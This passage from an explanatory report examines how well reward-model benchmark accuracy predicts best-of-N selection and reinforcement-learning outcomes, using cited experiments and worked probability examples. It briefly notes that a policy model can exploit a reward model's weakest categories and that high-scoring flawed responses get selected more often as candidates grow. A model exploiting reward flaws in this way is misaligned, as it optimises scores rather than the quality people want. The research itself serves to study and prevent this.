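| Preferring a wrong long mathematical solution | About 30% (50%) | Huang and colleagues' reasoning pairs | No clear effect from 8 to 70 billion parameters | Step labels help locate the error | Reasoning can help, especially when comparing both solutions |
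| Preferring faulty code | 26.2% (50%) | JudgeBench, code | Helps, according to *Themis* | Unclear | Reasoning helps general models; running the code would expose failures on the inputs tried |
| Missing a broken instruction | 33.8% (75%) | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Unclear: a 1.7-billion-parameter model slightly beats one with 70 billion | Probably helps | Programs probably help, but their separate effect is unknown |
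| Misjudging flattery | 40.6% (about 50%) | Edited pairs judged by people | Unclear | Training against flattery raised the rate to 44.4% | Untested |
| Preferring a wrong answer that is more elaborate | 29.9% (50%) | RM-Bench, hard comparisons | Helps: accuracy rises from 54.8% to 70.1% between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters | Helps, sometimes at the cost of easy comparisons | Untested |

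## What accuracy predicts when a reward model is used

Accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N selection, at least when the models compared range from poor to good. It predicts less well how useful the reward model will be for training a policy model. Among reward models that are already decent, a higher benchmark score often doesn't lead to a better policy model, and in one 2024 experiment the higher-scoring reward models tended to produce worse ones.

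### Selecting the best of several responses

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. One language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions, explicit instructions and open-ended requests. The researchers graded the response each reward model scored highest. The average grade of a reward model's chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with its average score on RewardBench 2.

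Of the RewardBench 2 domains, Factuality best predicted the results. The mathematics domain predicted selection well in both mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven benchmarks directly tests those skills.

The correlation is so high partly because the 113 models differ so much in quality, but a developer usually chooses among a few good ones. If the relationship is linear and the scatter is the same throughout, the correlation would be only about 0.51 among models whose scores are a third as spread out.

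The format of the accuracy test also affects how well it predicts performance in use. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among five responses, written either by one language model or by five different ones. A reward model's rank on sets with one better response and several worse ones generally predicted how well it chose among the five better than its rank on pairs did. Rank on the original RewardBench was a poor predictor. The paper lists only eight scalar reward models, too few to give much weight to small differences between correlations.

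### Reinforcement learning with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. An existing version of it trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

The reward models with the lowest RewardBench 2 scores produced worse trained models, so the benchmark did help to identify them. Between benchmark scores of 49.8 and 68.5, however, a higher score made little difference, and the trained models scored about the same as the comparison model's 60.3. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may hide some differences, because a reward model that did damage late in training would still be judged by the earlier peak.

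Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy model started from different models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve Tulu 3 8B SFT, although both language models descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also gave higher RewardBench 2 scores, so a developer who picked the top scorer could have ended up with a worse policy model.

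Results also dropped, though less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Relaxing the penalty that keeps the policy model close to its starting point did not remove the effect of different origins. Other accuracy benchmarks had the same weakness. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the top model's training recipe with a suitable base model, instead of using that model itself.

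### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested how training with reward models affects real users. They collected 8,000 prompts and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each. Nine reward models scored the same responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and the response at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one.

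The researchers trained a copy of the language model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs without further scoring. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024, comparing the nine trained models and three unmodified ones. The table shows the Arena scores beside each reward model's accuracy on the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations.

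| Reward model used | Correctness | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original language model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
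| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so five of the nine reward models brought no detectable improvement. On the usual Elo scale, the 44 points between the best and worst results mean voters would prefer the best model to the worst about 56 percent of the time.

The correlation between the two columns is 0.60, but it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy on human votes was a better predictor than correctness. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores, but with only nine reward models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The votes used to measure accuracy came from the same site as the votes used to judge the trained models, which probably helped accuracy on human votes predict the scores.

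RewardBench accuracy correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Of three reward models compared earlier, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked above ArmoRM on RewardBench, and ArmoRM above OffsetBias, but their order was reversed after training. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the result doesn't mean that a very low score is a good sign.

Ranking whole language models correctly did not predict good results either. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 language models almost exactly as voters did, but it produced one of the weakest results here. A likely reason is that this kind of training compares responses from a single language model, so recognising which language model is generally better does not help.

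A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted Arena score better than its average accuracy did. When the researchers used scores near the bottom of each model's range across categories such as mathematics, coding and easy prompts, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy model can exploit a weakness in any area. They also tried many measures on the same nine reward models, so the best correlations are probably somewhat too high.

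### Rare errors and best-of-64 selection

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair equal weight, while best-of-N selection uses only the response at the top. Suppose 1 response in 100 has a flaw that makes a reward model rank it above everything else, and that the model ranks all other responses perfectly. If $f$ is the share of flawed responses, the chance that a random pair contains exactly one is

$$2f(1-f) = 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 1.98\%$$

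The reward model would have a pairwise accuracy of about 98 percent. In best-of-N selection, however, it picks a flawed response whenever there is at least one among the $N$ candidates, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

| Candidates | Selections with a flawed response to pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 47.4% |
| 256 | 92.4% |

A reward model with 98 percent accuracy would choose a flawed response almost half the time when picking from 64 candidates. Testing it on sets of four would reveal little more than testing it on pairs, because a flawed response would appear among the three wrong responses only about 3 percent of the time.

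Low accuracy can be just as misleading. A second reward model might order the better half of responses perfectly and always place them above the worse half, but order the worse half at random. A quarter of random pairs come entirely from the worse half, and the model gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5 percent. In best-of-16 selection, it would still pick the best response unless all 16 came from the worse half, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening.

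Real reward models do make errors that grow with the number of candidates. Frick and colleagues plotted the quality of the selected response as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On the Python benchmark MBPP-Plus, many reward models selected better programs at first and then worse ones, as more candidates gave them more chances to pick a bad program with a high score. Average accuracy on pairs cannot show when this decline begins.

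### The spread of scores

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses how far apart they are. Each update makes a response more or less probable depending on how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy model barely changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

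*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures the spread by the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy model's own responses:

$$\text{Var}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses to the same prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average true quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance, averaged over prompts, to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

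A less accurate reward model can improve a policy model faster at first. In a small example, the policy model is equally likely to write responses A, B and C, whose true values are 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Reward model | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairwise accuracy | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small spread | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 100% | 1 |
| Large spread | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 67% | 15 |

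In the simplest policy model, which has a separate adjustable value for each response, the second reward model initially raises true quality 15 times as fast as the first, because it strongly discourages A. Its mistake matters later, when training starts to favour B over C. The less accurate reward model could therefore give the better result if training is limited.

The researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing the variance of their scores, because multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold without making the reward model any better. The variance also depends on the policy model. A reward model that separates terrible answers from passable ones, but hardly distinguishes passable from excellent, gives a large variance for a weak policy model and a small one for a strong policy model. A benchmark score that ignores the policy model can't reflect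 this difference.

The proof that training with an accurate reward model can be slower than training with an inaccurate one uses the same simple kind of policy model and assumes exact updates. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a substitute reward with a larger spread worked better than training on the true reward.

A large spread in scores can also harm training. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that score differences help when they separate better responses from worse ones, but mislead training when the responses are equally good. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests for this problem. The paper proposes measuring both the chance that a better response scores higher and the chance that equally good responses get the same score. Most benchmarks measure only the first,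 because every test item has a winner.

Their remedy is to estimate how uncertain each score is and give the same reward to responses whose scores are too close to separate. They report that training with these grouped rewards was never significantly worse than training with the original scores, and was often much better, on two mathematics benchmarks and one for instruction following.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

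Accuracy also weights every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on reinforcement learning.

The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad response a high score, because training then makes that response more common. A middling score can also do harm if the policy model produces the bad response more often than the best one. The model may then keep producing the bad response for a long time before training leads to a better one.

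An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the average score of the policy model's responses, because training discourages that response anyway. The exception is a response that is actually the best available, since a low score prevents the policy model from learning it. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect, but the proof covers only a limited period of training, and the longer that period, the more improbable the responses have to be. A rare, flawed response with a very high score can therefore still become a problem.

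The helpful errors are the most surprising. Suppose the best response has a true value of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a value of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all the others have a value of −1. The average is −0.62. In the paper's simplified setting, the push towards a response is its probability times its advantage over the average:

$$\text{best: } 0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016, \qquad \text{mediocre: } 0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$$

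With perfectly correct scores, training initially pushes about 18 times as hard towards the mediocre response as towards the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average score falls to −0.98, and training pushes only towards the best response. The error lowers accuracy but helps the policy model reach the best response sooner.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a looser accuracy measure. It counts an item as correct if the preferred response scores highest, as usual, or if all the other responses score below the policy model's average. This can be too loose, because it also passes items where the reward model gives an excellent response a very low score.

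Researchers tested the new measure by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. The new measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but all correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the responses, so the weak correlations don't seem to come only from ArmoRM's errors.

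Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the improvement much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training did. A developer can therefore learn more by testing reward models on those prompts than by comparing their public scores, although even accuracy on those prompts did not explain most of the differences between training runs.
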